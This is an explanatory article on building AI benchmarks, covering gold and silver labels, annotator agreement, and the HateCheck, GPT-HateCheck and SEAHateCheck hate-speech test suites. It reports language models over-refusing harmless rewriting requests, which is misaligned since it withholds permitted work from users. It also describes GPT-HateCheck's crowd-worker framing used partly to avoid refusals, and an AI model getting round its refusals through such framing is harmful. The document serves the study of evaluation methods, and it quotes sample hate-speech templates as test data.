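# Gold and silver test cases: human validation, scale and realism in benchmark construction

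## What makes a test case gold or silver

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and researchers use it to measure and compare AI models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, for example, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is exact match with the expected answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning.

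A test case, or item, is the smallest unit of a benchmark and consists of one input and its expected answer. Suppose a benchmark tests whether a model can check claims about products against their descriptions. An input might pair the shop listing "Folding desk lamp, oak base, three brightness levels, cable included" with the claim that the base is oak. The expected answer, or label, is Correct. The label is Incorrect for the claim that the base is steel, and Unknown for the claim that the lamp weighs 1.2 kilograms, because the listing gives no weight.

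An annotator is a person who follows written guidelines to assign such labels or judge whether items are fit for use. The builder usually has a label in mind before any annotator sees the item, but this intended label can be wrong. For example, a writer who tries to contradict a claim may produce a listing that neither supports nor contradicts it.

Wrong labels in a test set, known as label noise, make a model lose points for right answers and gain points for repeating the mistake. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites an audit of ten popular benchmarks by Northcutt and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that even a small share of mislabelled items can substantially distort model rankings.

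### The scale of label quality

Researchers grade labels by the names of metals. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, a benchmark from Amazon built on product claims much like those about the lamp, set out three grades:

- **Gold:** trusted experts in the subject verify and settle the labels by hand. Accuracy approaches 100 percent, at high cost.
- **Silver:** the labels come with high confidence but without an exhaustive human check, typically from a consensus of several annotators or from a very reliable automatic procedure. Some are wrong.
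- **Bronze:** the labels come from rules of thumb, dictionary look-ups or weak models. They are quick to make and contain many errors.

The terms gold and silver can be extended from labels to whole test cases. A test case is gold if people have individually checked and accepted it. It is silver if its text or label came from a model and people have not individually checked it. An expert who inspects 400 of 12,000 items learns a good deal about the other 11,600, but those remain silver because no one has checked them individually.

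Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, warn that even a careful gold set may contain mistakes and inconsistencies, which can make a model appear wrong when the annotator was. It can also be hard to find out what annotators were asked to do. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, examined papers in which people rated long machine-written texts and found rater guidelines in only about half of them.

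### Where "silver standard" came from

The term goes back at least to February 2010, when the biomedical project CALBC published its first journal paper, *CALBC silver standard corpus* (2010). The project dealt with software that finds the names of genes, diseases and species in research abstracts. Gold collections for testing such software were limited to a few thousand documents because someone had to read every one. In *The CALBC Silver Standard Corpus for Biomedical Named Entities*, Rebholz-Schuhmann, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2010) ran four automatic taggers over 150,000 abstracts from the medical database Medline. They kept a label wherever at least two taggers had marked the same stretch of text.

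A few months later Hahn, Tomanek and colleagues (2010), in *A Proposal for a Configurable Silver Standard*, credited CALBC with the idea and tested such labels against a biologist's. The biologist marked every gene and protein in 3,236 abstracts, and five taggers then processed the same texts. When two taggers had to agree, 87 percent of the silver labels matched the biologist's, and they covered 66 percent of what the biologist had marked. When three had to agree, 96 percent matched but coverage fell to 49 percent, a loss of about a quarter of the mentions that the looser rule had caught.

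CALBC also used its silver corpus to test outside software. *Assessment of NER solutions against the first and second CALBC Silver Standard* (Rebholz-Schuhmann, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2011) reports a contest with twelve outside teams. The two best average scores, 86 and 85 percent, went to systems trained on CALBC's own silver labels, while the best of the original taggers reached 76 percent. A high score therefore meant agreement with the taggers' consensus, including any mistakes in it. *Overview of DrugProt task at BioCreative VII* later objected that the quality of the corpus remained unclear because there was no gold set. The biologist's 3,236 abstracts partly answer this objection for genes and proteins, but the other categories had no such check.

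Other projects define these levels differently. *The Parallel Meaning Bank* (Abzianidze, Bjerva and colleagues, 2017), a collection of translated texts with formal descriptions of their meaning, grades each layer of annotation separately. A layer is gold once a person has checked it, silver if it contains at least one manual correction, and bronze if it contains none. In February 2017, the layer of meaning tags for English had 316 gold documents, 17,479 silver and 267,359 bronze. *Evaluating Scoped Meaning Representations* (2018) uses the same three levels. By that standard, CALBC's corpus would be bronze, since no person had corrected any of it.

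### Who wrote the item, and who checked its label

"Silver" also doesn't distinguish between who writes an item's text and who decides its label, which are separate choices for a builder. Scientists wrote all of CALBC's abstracts and machines supplied only the labels, whereas in SynthAVE a model wrote the texts as well.

| Author of the text | A person checked each label | No person checked each label |
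|---|---|---|
| People | Hahn and colleagues: 3,236 research abstracts, marked up by a biologist | Rebholz-Schuhmann and colleagues: 150,000 research abstracts, marked up by four taggers |
| A model | Scarinci and colleagues: 1,416 product texts whose labels an expert settled | Scarinci and colleagues: 10,910 product texts that no person inspected |

A machine-made label may be wrong, and a machine-written listing may be unlike anything a shop would publish even if its label is correct. An annotator who checks only labels will not fix the unrealistic text. A single benchmark can include both gold and silver cases. For example, SEAHateCheck, a suite of tests for hate-speech detectors, has a set of each.

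SynthAVE contains both gold and silver cases. Scarinci and colleagues sampled real products from a large catalogue in Spanish, French, Italian and German, and had a model write a synthetic variant of each, with one claim and one intended label. This gave 12,726 items. Seven language models, each with three prompts, then judged every item, giving 21 verdicts per item. The most common verdict matched the intended label for 11,310 items, and the builders accepted these without human review. The other 1,416 went to an expert, who found the intended label wrong in about two thirds of them.

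### Votes and agreement

A builder with several verdicts on one item needs a rule for turning them into a label. Under a majority vote the item takes the label that most annotators chose. Under unanimous agreement it stays in the benchmark only if every annotator chose the same label, a stricter demand that the analogy benchmark ParallelPARC makes and that affects which items survive. Here are invented verdicts from three annotators on six claims about the lamp:

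| Claim | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base is oak | Correct | Correct | Correct | 3 of 3 |
| The base is steel | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | 3 of 3 |
| It weighs 1.2 kg | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 3 of 3 |
| It is dimmable | Correct | Correct | Unknown | 1 of 3 |
| It is cordless | Incorrect | Incorrect | Unknown | 1 of 3 |
| It is a wooden lamp | Correct | Incorrect | Unknown | 0 of 3 |

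Unanimity keeps three of the six items. A majority vote keeps five, and the wooden lamp gets no label under either rule.

Fleiss' kappa sums up such a table in one number. Raw agreement will not do, because annotators who guess also agree some of the time, and more often when there are few labels to choose from. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give the formula as

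κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement to expect by chance. For Po, count the pairs of annotators who agree on each item, divide by the number of possible pairs, and average over the items. The lamp table has 11 agreeing pairs out of 18, so Po = 0.61. For Pe, take the share of all verdicts that went to each label, square the shares and add them up. Each of the three labels received 6 of the 18 verdicts, so Pe = 3 × (1/3)² = 0.33. Kappa is then (0.61 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.42. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would give, and negative values mean less than that.

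Kappa measures whether annotators agree, not whether they are right. Three people who misread the guidelines in the same way would have a kappa of 1. The 21 judges in SynthAVE had a kappa of 0.757, and Scarinci and colleagues did not want it much higher, since judges with different weaknesses can cancel out each other's errors. The judges still shared many errors. The average correlation between two judges' mistakes was 0.36, so by the usual correction, 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36), the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

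The builders therefore had a person audit 400 of the items on which the panel and the intended label agreed. The auditor overturned none of the 100 unanimous verdicts and 12 (4 percent) of the 300 split ones. Split verdicts made up 59.2 percent of the accepted items, and accepted items made up 88.9 percent of the benchmark, so the estimated error rate is 0.889 × 0.592 × 4 percent, or about 2.1 percent. Because this puts the estimated accuracy at 97.9 percent, Scarinci and colleagues call their labels silver and advise readers to treat differences of less than about two points between systems as unresolved.

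That estimate is a little generous because it assumes that the single expert who settled the 1,416 disputed items made no mistakes and that the unanimous items contain no errors. A sample of 100 unanimous items had no errors, but their true error rate could still be up to about 3 percent, which would add roughly one point to the total. However, a second annotator who relabelled the same 400 items without seeing the first annotator's answers overturned only 5 of the panel's verdicts.

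### What the cheap items measure

Human checking costs about as much for the ten-thousandth item as for the first, while generating an item costs almost nothing. The machine verdicts in SynthAVE cost $290.50 for the whole benchmark, or about two cents per product, which covers the model calls but not the expert's hours. Bean and colleagues found that 31.2 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed contained items generated by language models, and 43.3 percent contained items newly written by hand. The meaning of a score on generated items depends on three properties of the items, which can vary independently.

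An item is valid if it tests what it is meant to test and has the correct label. According to *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026), items commonly lose validity by requiring an unintended skill, such as coping with an odd format or knowing an irrelevant fact. Difficulty is how often the models under test fail the item. Realism is how closely the item resembles what a system encounters in use. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) separates realism of content from realism of style, because an item can have one without the other.

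The claim that the lamp has an oak base is a valid but very easy item. If someone mislabels it Incorrect, it becomes one of the hardest in the set, since every model that reads the listing properly will fail it. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, reports a similar effect in published tests, where questions with writing flaws tend to be harder for models than questions without them. A low average score is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark is demanding in the way its builder intended. Realism does not guarantee validity either. A seller might well describe the lamp as wooden, but the annotators in the table could not settle whether that claim is correct. An item based on three flawless paragraphs about a desk lamp could be valid and difficult but unrealistic, because no shop would produce it.

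How much realism matters depends on what the score is for. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares generated questions with real people's queries for a system that looks up information such as class schedules and exam deadlines. The real queries were often a single phrase and mostly concerned the same few pages, while the generated ones were detailed and spread over many documents. A program that ignores the question and always returns the five most requested pages scored 0.545 on the real queries and 0.233 on the generated ones. The generated questions also always had an answer, because a model had written them from the documents, whereas nearly half of the real ones needed live data or a refusal.

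*AgentSearchBench* (2026) tests methods for finding a suitable AI agent for a task. The methods scored lower on realistic queries than on synthetic ones, partly because a realistic query may have no good match among the available agents, but they ranked in much the same order on both. The synthetic queries were therefore good enough for choosing between methods, though they overstated how often a search would succeed in practice.

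## GPT-HateCheck: language models write the tests and a filter checks them

HateCheck (2020) and GPT-HateCheck (2024) are benchmarks for hate-speech detectors. They cover the same target groups and mostly the same abilities, so they allow a fairly direct comparison between hand-written and generated test cases. People wrote HateCheck and checked every item. A language model wrote GPT-HateCheck, a second model filtered it, and people checked about a sixth of what was left.

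Both are collections of functional tests. A functional test is a group of test cases that all check one narrow ability, such as whether a detector classifies "I don't hate [GROUP]" as harmless.

### HateCheck: short sentences with one clear label

Researchers used to score a hate speech detector mainly on held-back posts from the dataset it was trained on. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) argued that a detector can do well on such posts with a crude rule, such as always treating certain words as hateful. A single accuracy figure will not reveal the rule. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, and listed 59 abilities, or functions, worth testing. They kept 29, of which 18 cover kinds of hate, such as threats or hate phrased as a question, and 11 cover harmless text that resembles hate.

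Most HateCheck items come from templates. The template "I hate [GROUP]" produces seven test cases, one each for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Röttger and colleagues generated 3,495 items from 460 templates and wrote another 406 individually. They built each harmless item as a close copy of a hateful one, so "I love [GROUP]" is paired with "I hate [GROUP]". A detector that reacts only to the name of the group will misclassify one of the two.

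The items are deliberately plain and average just under nine words. If a detector misclassified a sentence containing both a slur and a swear word, researchers could not tell which word had caused the error. Röttger and colleagues also wanted labels that nobody would dispute. They left out humour, for instance, because whether a joke is hateful depends on the reader's values.

Ten trained annotators, paid £16 an hour, then checked the items, and five judged each one. Fleiss' kappa was 0.93. For all but 22 of the 3,901 items, at least four of the five annotators chose the intended label. Röttger and colleagues dropped those 22, and they also dropped all other items from the same templates so that no group would have fewer items than the others. This removed 173 items in total and left 3,728. Annotators could also flag an item as unrealistic, and no item received more than one flag.

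The detectors of the time did badly on some of the functional tests. Two versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, correctly classified only 12 to 13 percent of the harmless sentences that negate a hateful one, such as "No [GROUP] deserves to suffer". Of two commercial detectors, Google Jigsaw's Perspective classified 3.8 percent of these sentences correctly and SiftNinja 96.2 percent, but SiftNinja scored well only because it labeled nearly everything harmless, and it caught just 9 percent of the hateful items. Röttger and colleagues warned against reading much into a good score, since passing a functional test shows only that a detector lacks one specific weakness.

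### From templates to prompts

Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) argue in *GPT-HateCheck* that the sentences in HateCheck's templates are too simple to resemble what people post online. They also object that each template uses the same words for every group, although real hate draws on different stereotypes for different groups, such as crime for immigrants. A detector could therefore do well on HateCheck's tests for a group and still miss the abuse that its members receive.

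GPT-HateCheck keeps HateCheck's seven groups and 24 of its 29 functions, omitting the five about misspellings. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generated the text. A system prompt told the model that it was a crowd worker writing messages for a hate-speech research project, partly so that it would not refuse, and asked for varied styles and lengths. A second prompt asked for a number of messages that fit an instruction, such as "express strong negative emotions against [GROUP]".

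Jin and colleagues first wrote prompts from HateCheck's definition of each function. If the results were poor, they rephrased the instruction, then added an example from HateCheck, and for functions about slurs they supplied a list of slurs. They tested the prompts on one group, Black people, and then used them unchanged for all seven groups. They planned to generate 40 messages for each pair of group and function, and the model returned 5,874 candidates.

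Rephrasing an instruction can change what a test measures. One HateCheck function covers abuse of groups that HateCheck's definition of hate speech does not protect, such as artists or capitalists, and labels that abuse non-hateful. The GPT-HateCheck prompt asked for abuse of "non-minority groups" instead. Jin and colleagues' example for this function attacks heterosexual people and is labeled non-hateful. That label is wrong under HateCheck's definition, which protects people on grounds of sexual orientation.

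### The entailment filter

GPT-3.5 did not always follow its instructions, so each candidate had to pass a filter. Jin and colleagues did not use a hate-speech detector for this, because detectors fail on the difficult functions and cannot tell whether a message fits a function at all. (A filter of the same kind as the models under test brings a further risk, which arises with the grammar benchmark BLiMP.) They used an entailment model, which takes a text and a hypothesis about it and scores whether the text supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They dropped the "neither" score and turned the other two into a probability:

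P(hypothesis holds) = e^E / (e^E + e^C)

where E is the model's raw score for support and C its raw score for contradiction. Because "neither" is no longer an option, a message that has little to do with a hypothesis can still pass it.

Each function has its own hypotheses, and a candidate stays only if it passes all of them. For F15, the function for negated hate, the filter first tests the hypothesis "That text contains a negation." It then deletes the negation words and tests whether the remaining text contains hate speech against the group. The table applies both steps to four messages. The first adapts a HateCheck item, the second resembles a candidate that the filter rejected, and the last two are invented. The results assume the entailment model judges every hypothesis correctly.

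| Message | Negation? | After deleting the negation | Hateful now? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No [GROUP] deserves to suffer | Yes | [GROUP] deserves to suffer | Yes | Kept |
| [GROUP] deserve to be celebrated | No | | | Rejected |
| [GROUP] do not live on this street | Yes | [GROUP] live on this street | No | Rejected |
| [GROUP] are not just rude, they are useless | Yes | [GROUP] are just rude, they are useless | Yes | Kept |

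The last message is hateful, but it would enter the benchmark labeled non-hateful because none of the hypotheses for F15 is used to check whether the original sentence is harmless.

The function for harmless homonyms of slurs has a similar gap. One HateCheck item for it uses "queer" in the old sense of "strange". The filter checks that a candidate is neither hateful nor about the group, but not that it contains a homonym. So it accepted "I hope you have a transparent and fulfilling day!" as a test for trans people, although "transparent" only starts with the same letters as "trans".

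The filter kept 4,731 of the 5,874 candidates, or 81 percent. It kept 91 percent of the messages about Black people but only 74 to 83 percent of those about each of the other six groups, probably because Jin and colleagues had tuned the prompts only for messages about Black people. Templates mostly avoid such imbalances because they use the same sentences for every group.

Pass rates also varied by function. The five lowest were for harmless homonyms, negated hate, hate that appears only in a later clause, hate that appears only in a later sentence, and neutral statements about a group. When asked for a neutral statement, for example, the model tended to write praise. Recognising such text is a different skill from writing it. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (Das, Pandey and Mukherjee, 2023) had already tested GPT-3.5 as a detector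 on HateCheck, where it classified 91 percent of the negated hate correctly.

### What the human check found

Crowd workers checked the 795 candidates about trans people and the 156 that target no protected group. Three workers scored each message from 1 (not hateful) to 5, and an average above 3 counted as hateful. Kappa for the resulting labels was 0.63. The workers' label matched the intended one for 91.48 percent of all candidates and only slightly more often, 92.65 percent, for those that passed the filter.

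In a separate task, three workers judged whether each message fitted its function, with a kappa of only 0.05. All three agreed on 49.3 percent of the messages, so any two of them agreed about 66 percent of the time. Most answers were "consistent", and the kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 64 percent agreement. By majority vote, 78.57 percent of the filtered messages fitted their function, but the workers agreed so little that their votes are nearly useless for identifying which ones.

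Jin and colleagues suspected that the workers had rushed through the guidelines, which describe 24 functions, so they asked a PhD student with expertise in the field to judge the same messages. The student judged that 83.28 percent of the messages fitted their function before filtering, and 88.57 percent of those that remained after it.

Those percentages imply that, by the expert's standard, the filter removed about 75 of roughly 160 unsuitable messages, along with about 130 suitable ones. It kept 744 of the 951 messages. Nearly two thirds of its rejections were mistakes, and about one in nine of the messages it kept was unsuitable. Losing suitable messages matters little when the model can write more at almost no cost, but it matters more if the losses are concentrated in particular kinds of message. The filter rejected messages most often for the functions that are also difficult for detectors.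 These estimates rest on one expert's judgements, which nobody repeated.

Having crowd workers check messages for hatefulness cost about $57 including the platform's fee, or six cents per message. At that price, labelling the whole finished benchmark would have cost less than $300. Checking function would have cost far more, because it needs an expert. The messages about the other six groups, 84 percent of the benchmark, are silver.

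### Diversity

Jin and colleagues measured diversity with self-BLEU. BLEU scores a text by how many of its short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each item in a dataset against all the others and averages the results, so a lower score means less repetition. For sequences of up to four words, HateCheck scored 0.761 and GPT-HateCheck 0.594. For sequences of up to two words, they scored 0.937 and 0.864.

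GPT-HateCheck is less repetitive than HateCheck, but the comparison penalizes HateCheck for its main design feature, which is reusing each template with different group names. A template filled with seven group names will score as highly repetitive however original the sentence is. Using one item per template would have better shown whether the language model writes more varied sentences than people do.

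### Does low perplexity mean realistic text?

To measure naturalness, Jin and colleagues used perplexity, which expresses how predictable a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability based on those before it. For a text of m tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/m) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Under OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, HateCheck averaged 67.47 and GPT-HateCheck 21.52. Jin and colleagues took this as confirmation that templates like HateCheck's produce rigid and unnatural text.

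However, GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 both learned to predict the next token from large collections of text, so text that GPT-3.5 writes by choosing likely tokens will tend to be likely under GPT-2 too. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) compared answers by people and by ChatGPT to the same questions, and ChatGPT's had lower GPT-2 perplexity both as whole texts and sentence by sentence. On 200 samples in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), machine text had an average perplexity of 30.2 and human text 40.0. In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), machine text that a Mistral model rewrote to sound human had a perplexity of 9.03, compared with 23.69 for the human reference. Since the machine text had lower perplexity in all three comparisons, lower perplexity does not necessarily mean more natural writing.

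Perplexity also tends to be higher for short texts. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used the same version of GPT-2 to score sentences from well-edited Wikipedia articles. Most sentences shorter than 25 tokens had a perplexity between 100 and 1,000, and the figure fell as texts grew longer. HateCheck's nine-word sentences would therefore score badly even if people had posted all of them. Perplexity can also fall when a text gets worse. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each text three times, average perplexity fell from 412 to 14. In *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022), adding a long string of nonsense before a sentence lowered its perplexity from 17.21 to 5.85.

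HateCheck also includes 760 deliberately misspelled items, a fifth of the dataset, and GPT-HateCheck has nothing comparable. A language model will give these items, such as words with spaces between the letters, low probabilities. Jin and colleagues included them when they calculated HateCheck's figure over the entire dataset.

The generated messages may still be more realistic. Many of the printed examples read more like posts than "[GROUP] are disgusting" does. But the perplexity figures are weak evidence of realism without a comparable figure for real posts of similar length, and the crowd workers were not asked how natural the messages seemed.

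In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared HateCheck with real posts. They drew 240,000 tweets at random from one day and had three people label each. Detectors reached an average precision of 87.2 percent on HateCheck and 9.4 percent on the tweets. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks hateful text above the rest, and a random ranking scores roughly the share of hateful text in the set. That share is 69 percent in HateCheck and below 2 percent in the tweets, so the rarity of hateful tweets explains much of the gap.

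The targets differed too. Much of the hate on Twitter was aimed at political groups, with the share reaching 66 percent in German, but HateCheck includes no political groups. GPT-HateCheck uses the same seven groups as HateCheck, so its more natural sentences do not fill this gap. Tonneau and colleagues did not test GPT-HateCheck, so we don't know whether its scores predict performance on real posts any better.

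### Were the generated tests harder?

Jin and colleagues ran both benchmarks on HateBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on posts from banned Reddit communities. It was less accurate on GPT-HateCheck for 13 functions and less accurate on HateCheck for 8, with 3 too close to call. The pattern depended on the label:

| HateBERT's results | HateCheck | GPT-HateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful functions with the lower accuracy | 1 | 10 |
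| Harmless functions with the lower accuracy | 7 | 3 |
| Average score for hateful messages | 0.911 | 0.765 |
| Average score for harmless messages | 0.633 | 0.356 |

A higher HateBERT score means that the model predicts a message is more likely to be hateful. HateBERT gave generated messages lower scores whatever their label, which lowers accuracy on hateful messages and raises it on harmless ones. Jin and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 often expressed hate without slurs or swearing, and that HateBERT relies heavily on such words. On three functions, including hate phrased as a question, accuracy differed by as much as 30 points. This is useful information about HateBERT that testing with HateCheck had not revealed.

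Yet GPT-HateCheck as a whole may be easier to sort into hateful and harmless messages than HateCheck. The average scores for the two kinds of message are 0.41 apart on GPT-HateCheck, compared with 0.28 on HateCheck, so a different cut-off might have removed many of the errors. HateCheck's harmless items are near copies of hateful ones, whereas GPT-3.5 wrote its harmless messages separately, so they can differ from the hateful ones in many ways at once.

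Emotion is one of those differences. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, used GPT-4o to label the emotion in 4,438 of the generated messages. Nearly all of the hateful ones, 2,976 of 2,983, expressed a negative emotion, compared with 523 of the 1,455 harmless ones. A rule that labeled negative messages hateful and all others harmless would therefore be right 88 percent of the time. HateBERT behaved somewhat like that rule. It correctly classified 91 percent of the harmless messages with a positive emotion but only 32 percent of those with a negative one, many of which objected to hate. The larger version of Llama Guard 3, a newer safety model from Meta, correctly classified 98 and 94 percent, respectively.

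The difficulty of generated tests also depends on which model wrote them. For *HateBench*, three people labelled each of 7,838 messages from six language models. Detectors did worse on messages from newer versions of the models. A 2023 version of GPT-3.5 wrote GPT-HateCheck's tests, so their difficulty may be a poor guide to how difficult a current model's tests would be.

### Why researchers still use the templates

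Jin, Wanner and Koya used HateCheck to test whether detectors treat groups differently, because only its templates change the group while keeping the rest of the sentence the same. They also cautioned that GPT-3.5's messages probably reflect the views of Western, educated, white and younger people. Later suites that extended the method to Singapore and Southeast Asia, such as SGHateCheck and *SEAHateCheck* (2026), also kept the templates.

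Detectors have improved a great deal on HateCheck since 2020, though unevenly. Smaller language models tested in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) still misclassified between 77 and 94 percent of the items that quote hate to condemn it. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current models, and all exceeded 0.95 in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless items. The weakest of the four on quoted hate classified 84 percent of those items correctly.

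At that level the overall score hardly separates the models, but the templates still show differences between them. Wang and Song compared 421 templates across all seven groups. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek's model 4.4 points more often. Hy4 missed the version about women in 30 templates. In 22 of these, it explained the statement as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but it recognised the same words about another group as an attack on a protected group. Generated messages could not have shown this so clearly, because those about women differ from the others in much more than the name of the group.

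All four models also failed on the same 26 items, about ten times as many as independent errors would produce. Of these, 24 are insults or threats against individuals or unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels them non-hateful because they do not attack a protected group, but the models classified them as hate speech. The models applied a broader definition of hate speech than HateCheck's, and the prompt in this test did not define the term.

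## SEAHateCheck: what human validation cost and what it found

Different teams built HateCheck and GPT-HateCheck and asked their annotators different questions. *SEAHateCheck*, which researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design published in March 2026, has a gold set and a silver set for the same functional tests in the same languages. Native speakers judged cases from both sets, which makes their cost and quality easier to compare.

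SEAHateCheck covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. The gold cases come from HateCheck-style templates, which people translated with help from language models. A language model wrote the silver cases using gold cases as examples.

### The forerunner in Singapore

Much of SEAHateCheck's method comes from *SGHateCheck* (Ng, Prakash and colleagues, 2024), an earlier suite for Singapore that covered Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish, the country's colloquial English. *SGHateCheck* took its Mandarin templates from an existing multilingual version of HateCheck. For the other languages, ChatGPT and Google Translate drafted translations, and at least two bilingual translators per language accepted, corrected or replaced them.

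The drafts saved more work in some languages than in others. For Singlish, the translators used ChatGPT's version of 371 templates out of 601 and wrote 153 by hand. For Tamil, they used 254 machine drafts and wrote 227 templates by hand. Some English sentences had no equivalent. Malay, for example, lacks a direct counterpart to one common English swear word, so the translators found another insult or dropped the template.

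Filling the templates with group names produced 21,152 cases, and annotators judged 10,926 of them. In Singlish, Malay and Mandarin, three people judged each case, and it was kept if at least two chose the intended label. This rule removed 157 of 8,075 cases, or 2 percent. Tamil had two annotators per case, so a single disagreement meant a tie, and Ng and colleagues dropped 375 of 2,851 cases, or 13 percent. Tamil still needed the fewest judgements per accepted case, 2.3 compared with 3.1 for the other three languages together, because each case had only two annotators. The figure for all four languages was 2.9.

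### Making the gold set

SEAHateCheck uses 655 templates per language, covering 22 functional tests. For Indonesian, the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 27 human translations to help it handle hateful text. The fine-tuned model then translated the whole set, and two native speakers edited the results line by line. For the other three languages, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o drafted the translations. Two translators per language started with one template for each functional test and reviewed these with local experts. They then used the finished translations as examples in the prompts for the next batch. The translators could choose a draft, edit it or write their own version.

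Local experts read each country's laws to decide which groups the templates should name. The protected categories include people living with HIV for the Philippines and Vietnam, and vulnerable workers for Thailand. The experts also listed common slurs.

One translated template can produce many test cases. The 2,619 finished templates produced 35,748 cases according to the paper's main table, or nearly 14 each (the text gives a lower total of 31,172). But a template with no slot for a group produces only one case, so the functional tests for swearing at objects or for abuse of an individual have just ten checked cases per language, while many others have more than 200.

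Annotators judged 16,415 cases, drawn from about ten templates for each functional test. Three native speakers per language, all trained in linguistics, labelled each case as hateful, non-hateful or nonsensical. They could also flag a case as unnatural or impossible to judge without more context. The team kept a case only if all three annotators chose the intended label and none flagged it. That left 13,579 cases, or 83 percent.

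### What the annotators caught

About 820 cases, 5 percent of those checked, turned out to be nonsensical because of translation errors or cultural mismatches. The team also discussed the most disputed templates with the annotators afterwards. Many of the faults they describe would be hard to find without a native speaker:

- In Vietnamese, "I'd rather die than date [GROUP]" does not work as hate speech when the group is children.
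- Some of the Thai slurs were too mild to make a sentence hateful, and some harmless Thai sentences sounded aggressive.
- Indonesian sentences that annotators called unnatural were often long, word-for-word translations from English.
- The Indonesian annotators came from two cities and disagreed about register. The word "dan" ("and") sounds too formal to people in Jakarta but not to people in Surabaya.

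In the Vietnamese example, the template works for most groups and fails only when a particular name fills the slot, so someone has to read the filled-in cases as well as the templates. When the template itself is faulty, it spoils a dozen or more cases, and the annotators reject the same mistake repeatedly. A builder could save some of that effort by having people read one or two cases per template first.

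### Writing silver cases from gold ones

The team made the silver set for both scale and realism. Templates miss colloquial expressions, such as the Indonesian insult "bajingan", but a language model could write more casual text and adapt it to the target group.

The SEAHateCheck team sorted the 13,579 gold cases by functional test and target group. For each combination, they put three to five gold cases in a prompt and asked for ten new ones. Three native speakers per language helped write the prompts over two rounds, adding instructions such as which slang to use. Each new case took its intended label from the gold cases in its prompt. This produced 19,802 silver cases, of which annotators checked 100 per language, or 2 percent of the total. The team used the same method to make 12,561 silver cases from SGHateCheck, and again had 400 checked.

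The silver set could not have been made without the gold set, because the prompts needed accepted examples for every combination of functional test and group, in a language for which no such collection existed. A smaller gold set might have been enough, since each prompt used only a few cases. But the model also learns from any flaws in its examples, and the team lists this dependence on the gold set's biases among the limitations.

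### Refusals and what they leave out

Safety training makes many language models refuse to write hate speech. To generate the silver set, the team tried Ministral 8B, from the French company Mistral, and SEA-LION v2.1, a model for Southeast Asian languages from the national programme AI Singapore. They chose SEA-LION because it refused fewer requests. They also decided against using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

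In *PersonaHate* (2026), a paper on generating training data about hate speech, three commercial models refused between 96 and 100 percent of direct requests. Asking the models to write as a particular persona cut the refusal rate to 30 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still refused 80 percent and Claude 3 Haiku 88 percent.

Refusals do more damage when they depend on the content than when they are random. A builder can get around random refusals by asking again, but content-dependent ones skew the dataset towards the groups and expressions that safety filters let through. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares refusals across genders, religions, sexual orientations and nationalities, and finds that models refuse harmful requests about some groups more often than about others. A benchmark written by such a model would have fewer or milder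 tests for the groups the model protects most, so a detector's weaknesses on those groups would be harder to see.

Models also refuse some harmless requests. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often nine models refused to rewrite hateful posts in inoffensive language. On two of three English datasets, the highest refusal rates were 17 and 20 percent. On the third, HateXplain, one model refused 32.5 percent of requests, probably because that dataset's posts name many more social groups. Several of HateCheck's harmless functional tests name a group too, and some quote hate to condemn it, so refusals could also reduce the number of harmless cases in a generated benchmark.

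SEAHateCheck has no overall shortage of hateful cases, which make up 71 percent of the silver set and 67 percent of the cases from templates. However, these counts use the intended labels. If a model writes something milder than the builder asked for, the case is still labelled "hateful", although a reader may not find it hateful. The team acknowledges that safety guardrails may have skewed the silver set, but readers cannot tell by how much from the published totals.

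### What an accepted case cost

The number of human judgements is a reasonable measure of the work involved, since generating the cases takes little effort. Three people judged each checked case in both sets.

| | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|
| Cases checked | 16,415 | 400 |
| Judgements | 49,245 | 1,200 |
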